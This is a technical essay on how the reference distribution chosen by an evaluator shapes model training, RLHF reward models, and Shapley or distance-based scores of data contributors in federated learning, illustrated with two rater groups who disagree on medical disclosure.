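# Whose reference distribution defines good behaviour when many groups shape a model

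## Groups, data and the standard a model is judged by

Most machine-learning models learn from material that many people supply, such as web pages, medical records, phone messages and ratings of a chatbot's answers. These people differ in language, circumstances and values, so their data differs too. To judge the finished model, or whether one contributor's data helped it, someone has to pick a set of cases with correct or preferred answers and compare the model's answers with those. The source of those cases and answers is the reference distribution, and whoever picks it is the evaluator. A contributor whose data differs from the reference can be rated poorly even if the data contains no mistakes.

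### How several groups shape one model

In the simplest arrangement, contributors pool their data and a developer trains a model on all of it. Federated learning is used when the data is too private or too large to move. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with a method called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. A central server picks a random fraction of the contributors, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each client trains it on local data and returns only the updated model. The server then averages the returned models, giving client k the weight n_k/n, where n_k is the number of examples that client holds and n is the total, so a client with ten times as many examples as another gets ten times the weight. The next round starts from this average.

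*A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026) still describes FedAvg as the standard method. Clients can be organisations as well as devices such as phones. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes networks of up to ten billion devices from collaborations between organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, in fields such as medicine or finance.

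Chatbots go through an additional training stage in which the data are human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train the second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to raise that number.

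Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b to σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model means choosing r so that these probabilities match the raters' choices. If 55% of comparisons favour a, the gap in reward is about 0.2, regardless of which raters preferred it. A language model that maximises this reward without any constraint will give answer a every time.

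RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as also including imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. AI models now supply some of the feedback too, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Preference labels differ from checkable answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters judge under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Lambert lists as an open question whether to treat disagreement among raters as noise or as a signal.

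### Distributions, losses and mixtures

A distribution D fixes how often each case x and answer y turn up together. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, write the expected loss of a model h as

L_D(h) = E_(x,y)∼D [ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

A model's loss is its average error, measured by a loss function ℓ, over many cases and their answers drawn from the reference distribution D. The same model has a different loss under a different D. Nobody can observe D directly, so the evaluator estimates the loss on a validation set, a finite sample from D that the developer holds back from training.

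It matters whose sample becomes the validation set because contributors mostly supply non-iid (not independent and identically distributed) data, meaning here that the distribution differs from one contributor to the next. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes several kinds of difference. People who write the same words slant their letters differently. Kangaroos appear mostly in photographs from Australia and from zoos. Some contributors hold far more data than others. Sometimes different people give the same input different labels, which the survey calls concept shift.

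Concept shift makes the choice of reference contentious. If all writers agree on which letter is which, one sufficiently flexible model can in principle suit them all, and the weight given to each writer mostly affects how quickly it does so. When people attach opposite labels to the same input, no single answer suits everyone, however much data is added. The survey suggests that some form of personalisation may then be essential. It also observes that most experiments on artificial non-iid data had varied only which labels each client held, not what the labels meant. Makris and colleagues' simulations, with ten clients and standard image benchmarks, are of this milder type, yet all seven averaging methods still lost accuracy when the clients' data differed.

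Groups with distributions D_1, D_2 and so on combine into a mixture:

D_λ = Σ λ_k D_k

The mixture weights λ_k, which are non-negative and sum to one, determine how much each group counts. Expected loss combines in the same proportions, L_D_λ(h) = Σ λ_k L_D_k(h), so a model can do very badly on a group with weight 0.05 while its total loss barely changes.

Pooling by data size fixes one such mixture, λ_k = n_k/n, so developers who use it have chosen a reference, though they may never have discussed it. Mohri and colleagues ask, "Which expected loss is federated learning seeking to minimize?" The usual defence, which Makris and colleagues repeat, is that weighting by size keeps the average model faithful to the underlying data. That is a good reason when the sample sizes match the population the model will serve, but often they do not. Phones generally join a training round only when they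 are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. This tends to happen at night, so the hour of training skews the sample towards some longitudes.

Mohri and colleagues give a simpler example. Suppose most of the training data comes from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are technical users, while most phones in use are of another kind, with only 5% technical users. The pooled model will fit the first population but be used mostly by the second. Counting every group equally would also be a choice of the group weights λ, and it needs its own defence. They propose leaving λ open and training for the least favourable case, an agnostic objective.

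### Where the reference enters

A reference distribution is used in the choice of data, the scoring of contributors, the training objective and the final test. Different people may control each of these, and nothing requires them to use the same reference.

Developers of language models first choose their data, filtering web text for quality. Sometimes they train a small model on Wikipedia and reject text to which it assigns a low probability. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, explain that a Wikipedia standard mainly preserves Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal register. It tends to remove minority dialects. This filter makes Wikipedia the reference before training begins, and a writer whose text it rejects is not counted at any later stage.

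Partners who train a model together may also want to know who contributed what, especially if they have money to divide. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, cite MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project among competing pharmaceutical companies. The simplest score is leave-one-out. The server combines everybody's updates, combines them again without contributor k's, and takes the difference in performance on its validation set. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages such differences over all the groups of partners that k could join. Both scores depend on whose cases are in the validation set.

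Raters face something similar when they apply for the work. Ouyang and colleagues selected their contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. This helps screen out raters who misunderstood the instructions, since they will also disagree with the researchers. But it also means that the researchers' own labels helped decide who could become a source of preferences.

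The training objective defines a reference distribution through its mixture weights, and in RLHF those weights depend on who did the rating. The pool of raters can be small. Ziems and colleagues note that Peking University used 28 internal annotators to build PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to their contractors, to themselves because they wrote the labelling instructions, and to the OpenAI customers whose prompts they used, and that none of these groups represented everyone the model would affect. To save money, they had only one rater for most comparisons, which makes it hard to see where the contractors disagreed. They add that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target when raters disagree. For text that mainly affects a minority group, one might want to give that group's raters more weight.

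In federated learning, engineers can test a finished model on held-out clients, whose data played no part in training. Makris and colleagues instead measured accuracy on one central evaluation set. InstructGPT's judges were mainly the contractors who had supplied its training data, and they preferred its largest version to the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. A second set of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the individual preferences of the 40 contractors. The result doesn't show how the model fares with people unlike either set of raters, and Ouyang and colleagues asked for further work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

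### Two groups and one number

People disagree about how much to tell a dying patient. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, about disclosing a terminal illness. AHCPR (1995), a US government health-research agency, said in a press release on the findings that ethnicity was the main factor in attitudes to truth-telling. Korean American and Mexican American respondents more often wanted the family to handle such decisions, while most African American and European American respondents wanted the patient to decide. Doctors differ too. In a study of cancer specialists described in the review *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, 16.3% of the Japanese doctors and 6.9% of the American doctors would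 leave disclosure to the family.

In a much starker, invented example, somebody asks an assistant whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the prognosis outright. The frank answer is yes, and 90% of raters in group A endorse it, compared with 20% in group B. All the raters read the question carefully and report what they think. The model receives the question but no information about who asked it, and outputs one number p between 0 and 1 for how strongly it backs the frank answer. Its loss on each rater is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater endorses the answer and 0 if not.

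For a population in which a share q endorses the answer, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right is disagreement within the population, which no choice of p can remove. The first term is zero at p = q, so training moves p towards the share of endorsers in the developer's chosen reference. For a mixture of the two groups, that share is 0.9λ_A + 0.2λ_B. An untrained model starts at p = 0.5. Training moves p towards 0.55 if the groups are pooled equally, and towards 0.725 if the pool has three raters from A for every one from B.

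| Reference used in training | p | Expected loss in A | Expected loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A and B equally | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| A and B, 3 to 1 | 0.725 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

Unlike this model, doctors can ask patients what they prefer. Blackhall and colleagues concluded that physicians should ask whether patients want the information themselves or would rather their families dealt with it. Ouyang and colleagues likewise suggested models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups. Research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models serve people with different values, has since taken up the idea. But many systems give everybody the same answer, so someone has to choose a single p. Group A's raters would set it at 0.9 and group B's at 0.2. A developer who weights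 the groups equally gets 0.55, while one who weights every rater equally, however many come from each group, may get 0.725. Each of these values minimises the loss under its own reference, so the loss function can't be used to decide which of them is good behaviour.

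## How a contributor's score depends on whose data is used to evaluate

Suppose groups A and B from the example each contributed the same number of ratings, and the developer wants to know how much each group helped. Most scoring methods need a measure of how good a model each combination of contributors would produce, and a rule for dividing the credit. Game theorists have studied such rules since the 1950s. The reference distribution affects the scores through the measure of model quality, before the credit is divided.

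### Utility, leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Call the set of contributors N and their number n. A utility function U assigns a number to every subset S of N: the performance of h_S, the model trained on that subset's data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, who proposed a way of valuing training data called Data Shapley, measure performance on a test set. Here utility will be the fall in expected loss on the reference distribution D, compared with the untrained model h_∅:

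U(S) = L_D(h_∅) − L_D(h_S)

Utility is zero when nobody contributes, positive when training helped on D, and negative when it left the model worse than before.

In federated learning, the server normally supplies the sample from D. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) describes a fixed validation set on the server as standard for this family of methods. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a small validation set that never leaves the server, so clients cannot see the cases that determine their scores.

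In this notation, the leave-one-out score of contributor i is

LOO_i = U(N) − U(N∖{i})

Leave-one-out scoring needs only one extra model per contributor, but it handles overlapping data badly. *Data Valuation in Machine Learning* (Sim, Xu and Low) gives the example of two owners with identical datasets and a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar training cases. Removing either owner's data leaves the predictions unchanged, so both owners score zero however useful their data is.

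The Shapley value gets round this by considering every order in which the contributors could have joined, and averaging what i adds on arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The formula is

φ_i(U) = Σ_(S ⊆ N∖{i}) [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

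The factor with the factorials is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With only two contributors, A arrives first in one order and second in the other:

φ_A = ½ [U(A) − U(∅)] + ½ [U(AB) − U(B)]

An exact calculation needs the utility of all 2^n subsets of contributors. For 20 contributors, that means training more than a million models. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders for adding the data, and stop partway through an order when adding more hardly changes performance. In federated learning, Pejo and colleagues explain, the server can reduce computation further by evaluating combinations of the updates it already has instead of retraining.

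The Shapley value is popular mainly because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms at once:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to U(N), the utility of the full group.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any subset scores zero.
- Additivity: if the utility function is a sum of two others, each contributor's score is the sum of their scores under those two.

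*The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) gives the proof, combining efficiency and the null-player rule into one axiom. Leave-one-out scores do not satisfy efficiency unless someone rescales them afterwards.

All four axioms take U as given. Cooperative game theory, as introduced in *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007), starts from the payoffs that each coalition can get and studies how to share them. That is reasonable for business partners dividing a profit, since they can usually agree on how to measure it. In machine learning, somebody has to choose the validation set used to measure the model's payoff. Symmetry requires equal scores for contributors who add equal amounts, but whether A and B add equal amounts depends on that choice.

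In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue that the axioms behind the Shapley value and its relatives secure some kinds of equity within a given game but do little to ensure that the whole process is fair. They examine choices that change how credit is divided without changing the final model. For example, many learning algorithms are undefined on very small datasets, so the evaluator has to invent a utility for very small coalitions. The software package opendataval ignores coalitions of fewer than five observations by default. Diehl and Wilson also describe computationally efficient algorithms that a biased evaluator could use to search a range of defensible utility functions for the one that most favours a chosen group.

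### Scoring the two groups

As before, 90% of raters in A and 20% in B endorse the frank answer, and training sets the model's output p to the share of raters in its data who endorse it. A coalition's utility is the untrained model's expected loss, 0.25, minus the expected loss of the model trained on that coalition's data.

| Who supplies the training data | p | Utility on A's data | Utility on B's data | Utility on an equal mixture |
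|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | +0.1600 | −0.4000 | −0.1200 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.3300 | +0.0900 | −0.1200 |
| A and B | 0.55 | +0.0375 | −0.0325 | +0.0025 |

When A's data is the reference, utility rises from 0 to 0.16 if A joins first. If A joins second, it rises from −0.33 to 0.0375, a gain of 0.3675. A's average contribution is therefore +0.264. With the same reference, B lowers utility by 0.33 when joining first and by 0.1225 when joining second, for an average of −0.226. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

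| Reference | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Leave-one-out, A | Leave-one-out, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's data | +0.264 | −0.226 | +0.368 | −0.123 |
| B's data | −0.261 | +0.229 | −0.123 | +0.368 |
| Equal mixture | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.123 | +0.123 |

The contributors' data and the four models are the same in every row, and all the ratings are honest. An evaluator finds that B did harm when using A's raters as the standard, and that A did harm when using B's.

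The scores under the equal mixture are tiny because training on everybody's data gains only 0.0025, which the two groups share. The gain is small because the untrained model happens to start at 0.5, close to the groups' best compromise of 0.55. If it had started at 0.2, each group would have scored 0.06 more. This is a small case of Diehl and Wilson's problem, in which the starting point affects the scores but not the trained models. The starting point shifts both groups' scores by the same amount, so it cannot explain why they differ under the other two references.

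### Choosing the reference means choosing the weights

The pattern in the table holds generally. Write U_k for the utility function that uses group k's data as the reference. Expected loss combines in proportion to the mixture weights λ_k, and the model h_S depends on who supplied the training data and not on the reference, so for every subset S

U_λ(S) = Σ λ_k [ L_D_k(h_∅) − L_D_k(h_S) ] = Σ λ_k U_k(S)

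The Shapley formula only subtracts utilities, multiplies them by fixed factors and adds them up. The weights therefore carry straight through:

φ_i(U_λ) = Σ λ_k φ_i(U_k)

A contributor's score under a mixture of the groups' references is the average of their scores under each group's reference, weighted by λ. An evaluator who uses such a mixture is therefore choosing λ, even if they don't realize it.

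This follows from the additivity axiom and the fact that multiplying a utility function by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant. Narahari states the axiom for weighted averages of two games and illustrates it with a cricket team, whose players' values before the toss are an average of their values if the team wins it and if it loses. Sim and colleagues mention two validation sets on separate servers, whose scores an evaluator can add. An evaluator can also split a validation set into single test cases, as Ghorbani and Zou do, so each case has a small effect on every contributor's score.

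If λ is the weight on A, the two scores in the example are

φ_A = 0.26375λ − 0.26125(1 − λ)

φ_B = −0.22625λ + 0.22875(1 − λ)

Both groups get a positive score only when A's weight in the validation set is between about 49.8% and 50.3%. A's score is negative below that range, and B's is negative above it. If the evaluator draws the validation set from a population with three members of A for every member of B, A scores +0.133 and B scores −0.113.

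B's leave-one-out score is also linear in λ, but it stays positive until A's weight reaches 75%. The scoring rule therefore matters even when the reference is fixed: with A at 60%, B scores −0.044 by the Shapley value and +0.074 by leave-one-out. The scores differ because leave-one-out only considers B joining after A, when B's ratings pull the model back from 0.9, while the Shapley value also counts the case where B joins first and takes the model down to 0.2.

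The derivation requires a performance measure that is an average over cases, such as expected loss or accuracy. With a measure that is not an average, such as the loss of the worst-off group, the weights do not carry over to the scores. The derivation also fails if the developer uses the validation set to tune the models, because h_S would then depend on λ. In both situations, scores would still depend on the reference, but the relationship would be less simple.

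Ghorbani and Zou tested a change of reference on real data. They trained a model to classify the sex of faces using a dataset in which 21% of the images showed women and 5% showed Black people, then computed the scores on a different dataset, built to balance sex and skin colour. Every training image with a negative score showed a man, and the most valuable fifth of the images showed women. When they removed the images with negative scores and gave the valuable ones more weight, accuracy on held-out images from the balanced set rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. Images of women were scarce in the training data, which probably made each of them more useful, but their scores also depended on using a test set that gave women as much weight as men.

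Scores can also shift when the reference still represents the same groups. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the validation inputs and kept the training data fixed. They tested nearest-neighbour models on artificial data and on records of credit-card default. As the noise grew, the training examples' Shapley values shrank towards zero and fewer of them were positive. Moving a validation case slightly changes its nearest neighbours, so the credit goes to different training examples. Shen and colleagues propose rescaling the noisy scores to match the spread and the share of positive values obtained with the clean validation set. This correction works well in their tests, but someone still has to decide which validation set counts as clean.

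Averaging over the reference also hides information. Under the equal mixture, A and B both score +0.001, although A's score is the average of +0.264 and −0.261 and B's is the average of −0.226 and +0.229. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that this is why choosing the training data with the highest Shapley values sometimes works no better than choosing at random. Validation accuracy averages over classes and subpopulations, so two examples with equal scores may help with different classes or subpopulations, and a developer who takes the top scorers can end up with duplicates or with data from a single class. They propose scoring each training example separately on individual validation cases, or on groups of similar ones, and combining the results so that extra help counts for less where the selected data already does well.

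The same idea is useful to an evaluator who doesn't want to select data. Because of linearity, anyone with a table of each contributor's score under each group's reference can calculate the score under any mixture of those groups. Publishing the table would let contributors apply their own λ instead of relying on a single score calculated with a λ that someone else chose.

### Scores based on distance

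Shapley values require trained models. A buyer choosing between data vendors often has only a small preview sample from each, and would like to compare them without training anything. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, propose to score a vendor by how close the vendor's distribution is to a reference distribution P*. They assume that each vendor's distribution P follows the Huber model, a standard tool of robust statistics:

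P = (1 − ε)P* + εQ

A share 1 − ε of the vendor's data comes from the reference distribution P*, and the remaining ε comes from another distribution Q, which can differ between vendors. Xu and colleagues call P* the ground truth and Q an outlier distribution. They allow Q to result from natural variation or deliberate corruption, and they model both the same way.

To measure closeness they use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Imagine computing some feature of every case, such as its length or its brightness, and comparing the feature's average in two distributions. If the distributions are identical, the averages agree for every feature one could try. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in a chosen class F can produce:

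d(P, P′) = sup_(f ∈ F) ( E_(x∼P)[f(x)] − E_(x∼P′)[f(x)] )

The class has to be restricted, because otherwise multiplying f by a big number could make the gap arbitrarily large. Its members are functions of limited size built from a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two cases are. *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent description that is easier to picture. The kernel gives each case a position in a space, usually one with very many dimensions. The average position of a distribution's cases is a point μ_P, and the MMD is the ordinary distance between two such points, ‖μ_P − μ_P′‖. To estimate it from two samples, one adds the average similarity within the first to the average similarity within the second, subtracts twice the average similarity between them, and takes the square root.

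The average position of a mixture is the mixture of the average positions, μ_P = (1 − ε)μ_P* + εμ_Q. Subtracting μ_P* leaves ε(μ_Q − μ_P*), so the vendor's value, defined as minus the distance to the reference, is

−d(P, P*) = −ε · d(P*, Q)

This is the result that makes MMD attractive to Xu and colleagues. The value falls in proportion to how much of the data comes from elsewhere, and in proportion to how different that other data is. Now let Q be the reference, with the vendor's data as before. Subtracting μ_Q from μ_P leaves (1 − ε)(μ_P* − μ_Q), and the value becomes

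−d(P, Q) = −(1 − ε) · d(P*, Q)

The vendor's distribution lies on the straight line between P* and Q, so moving closer to one means moving away from the other, and the vendor's values under the two references always add up to −d(P*, Q). A vendor whose data comes entirely from P* gets the best possible value, zero, when P* is the reference, but does worse than anyone who mixed in some data from Q when Q is the reference. The algebra doesn't determine which distribution is the truth, so one could equally well call Q the ground truth and describe the vendor's data as contaminated by P*.

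Suppose two ratings have similarity 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Group A's shares of "yes" and "no" ratings are (0.9, 0.1), and group B's are (0.2, 0.8). The distance between the groups is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99. A vendor's value is the negative of the distance between its ratings and the reference group's. A vendor who recruits 80% of raters from A and 20% from B therefore has a value of −0.20 with A as the reference and −0.79 with B as the reference.

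Xu and colleagues write that vendors may disagree about the reference distribution, that it may not be available in advance, and that dishonest vendors may tailor their data to it. They propose using an equal mixture of the vendors' own distributions instead.

In KAIROS, Zhu and colleagues turn the distance into a score for each training example. They take the example's average similarity to the validation cases and subtract its average similarity to the other training cases. The result tends to be positive for kinds of cases that are more common in the validation set than in the training data, and negative for kinds that are less common. Another term scores the label by how probable it is according to the validation data. With A's raters as the validation data, a "yes" to the frank answer scores −0.14 on this term and a "no" scores −1.27. Most of B's raters and one in ten of A's said no,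 and they would all get the low score for an honest opinion.

Zhu and colleagues call the validation distribution clean and the training distribution noisy, and they say the method gives "clear separation of low- and high-quality data". That description fits their benchmarks, which contain wrong labels, corrupted inputs and planted attacks. It would be wrong in the case of A and B, where the score measures how typical an answer is of group A, and typical answers count as high quality only because A's data was labelled clean.

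### When the majority is the reference

Some scoring methods need no validation set. Sim and colleagues list similarity to the aggregated data as one of the principles on which people have built such scores, and note that it may suit owners who cannot agree on what the model is for. In federated learning the comparison can use the model updates. Pejo and colleagues describe a method called adaptive weighting, which takes the angle between a client's update and the combined update of all the clients. The cosine of the angle is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server keeps a running average θ of 1 − cosine for each client and converts it into a score

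(1 − e^(−1/θ)) / (1 + e^(−1/θ))

which is highest for clients whose updates regularly point the same way as everybody's together.

The model for A and B has only one number to update. In the first round, A's ratings move it from 0.5 to 0.9, an update of +0.4, and B's ratings move it from 0.5 to 0.2, an update of −0.3. With equal amounts of data, the combined update is +0.05, which is in A's direction, so A has a cosine of 1 and a score of 1, while B has a cosine of −1 and a score of about 0.24. A's update is larger because A's opinions lie further from where the model started. If B supplied more than four sevenths of the data, the combined update would be negative and the scores would swap. Updates to real models have many dimensions, and the groups may agree on many of them, so actual cosines will seldom be this extreme.

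This method uses the FedAvg mixture as the reference, so contributors shape it in proportion to how much data they hold and how strongly that data changes the model. The server can run the method without its own standard for good answers. But nobody chose the FedAvg weights to judge contributors. When most clients have similar data, the combined update mostly reflects that data, and a client with different data scores low because its update differs from theirs.

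### The buyer's reply

A buyer of data might object that nothing is wrong with these scores. Suppose a clinic treats only patients whose views resemble group A's. Adding B's ratings to A's makes the model worse for those patients, so the clinic has good reason to buy only A's. Ghorbani and Zou call it reasonable and desirable for a score to depend on the task in this way, since a patient's record can be valuable for predicting one thing and useless for predicting another. *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition of the problem. The buyer has a target task and a validation set drawn from it, and a valuation is good if a model that weights its data sources accordingly makes few errors on that task.

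The objection is sound but limited. Once the reference is stated, −0.226 correctly measures how much B's ratings helped with group A's preferences. The clinic needs to know only that, and it wrongs nobody if it buys elsewhere.

People can misread a contributor's score as a measure of quality if they ignore which data was used to evaluate it. In an experiment with medical records from 22 British health centres, Ghorbani and Zou found that the data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suspected that this was because its patients were different. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham the people with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou did not rule out other causes. Someone who saw only the score could easily have concluded that the centre kept bad records.

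A low score can also lead a developer to remove the data, which Ghorbani and Zou recommend as a way to improve a model. If the developer drops B because of its score on A's data, the model's output rises from 0.55 to 0.9, which lowers the expected loss in A but more than doubles it in B. The clinic would be right to do this, but a company whose assistant serves both groups would make the product much worse for B based on a test that B's raters had no part in.

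The problem is sharper when scores determine pay, because contributors to a joint project are often also its users. According to Sim and colleagues, compensation in collaborative machine learning is usually some rescaling of the contribution score. If pay followed the scores literally, B would have to pay to take part when A's data is used to evaluate, because B's score is then negative, and A would have to pay when B's data is used. Ghorbani and Zou say they do not propose to compensate people exactly by their scores, and note that the method leaves out considerations such as privacy. Sim and colleagues warn that it may be hard to find a validation set that all the owners accept. According to Diehl and Wilson, whoever specifies the utility function must justify it. A buyer spending its own money on its own task can do this easily. A developer dividing a common payment between A and B would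 have to justify the weight given to each group in the validation set, and neither the Shapley formula nor the distance provides that justification.

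## Experiments on contributors with unusual data

A contributor with unusual data can get a low score because the evaluator's validation set contains no cases like theirs, or because it contains such cases but the scoring rule gives little credit for them. Sometimes a score changes because of a technical decision unrelated to the contributor, such as how the developer filled in missing entries. Distinguishing these causes matters because they have different remedies. The first requires new validation data, the second requires a different scoring rule, and the third requires the evaluator to check how stable the scores are.

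Few experiments isolate one cause. The main ones use small image classifiers, tables of records and two text-classification tasks, so it is unclear how large the effects would be for a chatbot trained on human ratings.

### Contributors missing from the validation set

To test for omission, an experimenter can keep the training data and the scoring rule fixed and change only the validation set. *VARS-FL* (2026) includes such a comparison for a method that chooses among 100 clients in a network of connected devices. The method scores each client by how much its update lowers the loss on the server's validation set. One version of the set is stratified, and the other has the same number of examples from every class. The random seeds and the final test set are the same for both. However, the comparison is between the finished models, whose performance can stay the same even if individual clients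 move far up or down the ranking.

Research on defences against sabotage provides a more direct test. The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. One client was an attacker who sent the server noise, and another was an honest client whose kind of data was missing from the server's validation set. The researchers' score combined each client's errors on the validation set with a comparison of how an input would have to change before each client's model changed its answer. Over 200 rounds, the score of the client with the missing kind of data overlapped with those of the other honest clients and stayed clearly apart from the attacker's.

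The researchers expected the omission to affect only the part of the score based on errors. They tested the combined score, so the result suggests that a second signal can protect an omitted client, but it doesn't show how far the client's score would have fallen without that signal. They describe the results as preliminary, and the test had only one omitted client and one type of attack.

Researchers who design contribution scores know about the problem. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods have a weakness because a server's validation set may be biased relative to the clients' data. The calculation for groups A and B shows that a change of reference can turn a positive score negative. There is much less evidence on how often this happens with real contributors, or how large the drop usually is.

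### A client who holds a whole class

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, studied clients they call Mavericks, which hold all or nearly all of the training examples of some class. One of their examples is a clinic that specialises in one disease and has the only records of it. Without that clinic, the model can't learn to recognise the disease. Huang and colleagues assume that the test data closely resembles all the clients' combined data, so the Maverick's class is part of the reference. If the Maverick still scores too low, the cause must be the scoring rule.

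The experiments simulated 50 clients and trained small neural networks on standard image datasets, such as handwritten digits and clothing. The server chose five clients in each round. In most runs, one client, the Maverick, held all the images of one class, and the others shared the remaining classes evenly. A single Maverick's Shapley value was below the average of the five chosen clients early in training and approached it later. With two or three Mavericks, their values were close to average.

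Huang and colleagues attribute the Maverick's low early scores to the difference between its update and everyone else's. Later in training, updates are smaller and more of the improvement comes from individual classes, which helps the Maverick. They also give a theoretical argument, but it is not a proof because some of its steps rely on what is "highly likely".

Arithmetic may explain part of the effect. Suppose a test has ten equally common classes. A Maverick holds every training example of one class, trousers, and each of four ordinary clients has enough examples to teach the model the other nine. An untrained model gets 10% right by guessing, and any one of the ordinary clients raises this to 90%. The Maverick alone leaves it at 10%, because a model that has only seen trousers will answer "trousers" every time. Once any ordinary client has joined, the Maverick adds 10 percentage points.

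The Maverick comes first in a fifth of the possible orders and adds nothing in those, so its Shapley value is 8 points. The four ordinary clients share the other 82 points. With more ordinary clients, each of them gets less credit for the same nine classes, while the Maverick's score hardly changes.

| Scoring rule | Ordinary clients | Maverick's score | Score of each ordinary client |
|---|---|---|---|
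| Shapley value | 4 | 8 | 20.5 |
| Shapley value | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 19 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 4, 9 or 19 | 10 | 0 |

All four rows use the same test. The Maverick scores less than half as much as an ordinary client when the server compares five clients at a time, as in Huang and colleagues' simulations, and more than twice as much when it compares twenty. Leave-one-out gives the Maverick all the credit because each of the others is replaceable. The example is idealised because it pools the data and measures accuracy. A real server instead averages the clients' models, and a very different update can do temporary damage.

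It is also debatable whether these scores are too low. Huang and colleagues call a score fair when a client's share of the credit equals its share of the data. They define the fairness of a client's score as

1 − |share of data − share of credit|

and focus on Mavericks that hold much more data than the others, for example more than half of the data in a round. Averaged over clients, fairness rose during training from slightly below 0.8 to nearly 0.85. They conclude that even an average score is unfair to a client with so much data.

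In the example with four ordinary clients, a Maverick with 60% of the data would need 54 of the 90 points to count as fairly treated, although the model would lose only 10 points without it. Its last few thousand pictures of trousers probably add very little. Payment by quantity is defensible as a way to cover the cost of collecting data, but the server could then just count the examples and would not need a contribution score.

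Low scores do more harm if they determine who takes part. Huang and colleagues selected clients with probabilities based on their relative Shapley values. In a test on clothing images where one client held all the images of trousers, this had no clear advantage over random selection, and the model learned slowly with both methods.

The paper also reports that Shapley-based selection failed to reach 99% of random selection's accuracy within 200 rounds. This claim is hard to rely on because the same sentence says Shapley-based selection reached that target in 72 rounds, and the paper's preceding paragraph says it needed about 100 rounds to get close to the maximum accuracy. The results table can't resolve the inconsistency because it has no column for Shapley-based selection.

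Another of their tests shows why a single score can mislead. When the server included the Maverick in every round, the model at first did better than with random selection, and about as well as if all clients had held evenly mixed data. Constant inclusion did harm in the long run, because the Maverick had more data than the other chosen clients combined and averaging tilted the model towards the Maverick's class. A low score for the Maverick in a late round may therefore be accurate for that round, even though the model could never have learned the class without the Maverick.

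Later researchers have worked on this problem. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) computes scores class by class. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* warns that selecting by score alone can sideline clients with rare but useful data, so it has the server sometimes choose clients at random. Its method reached up to 23% higher final accuracy than five earlier ones, but it also changes how the server estimates the scores, so including neglected clients may not account for the whole gain.

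### Rare classes and rare groups of people

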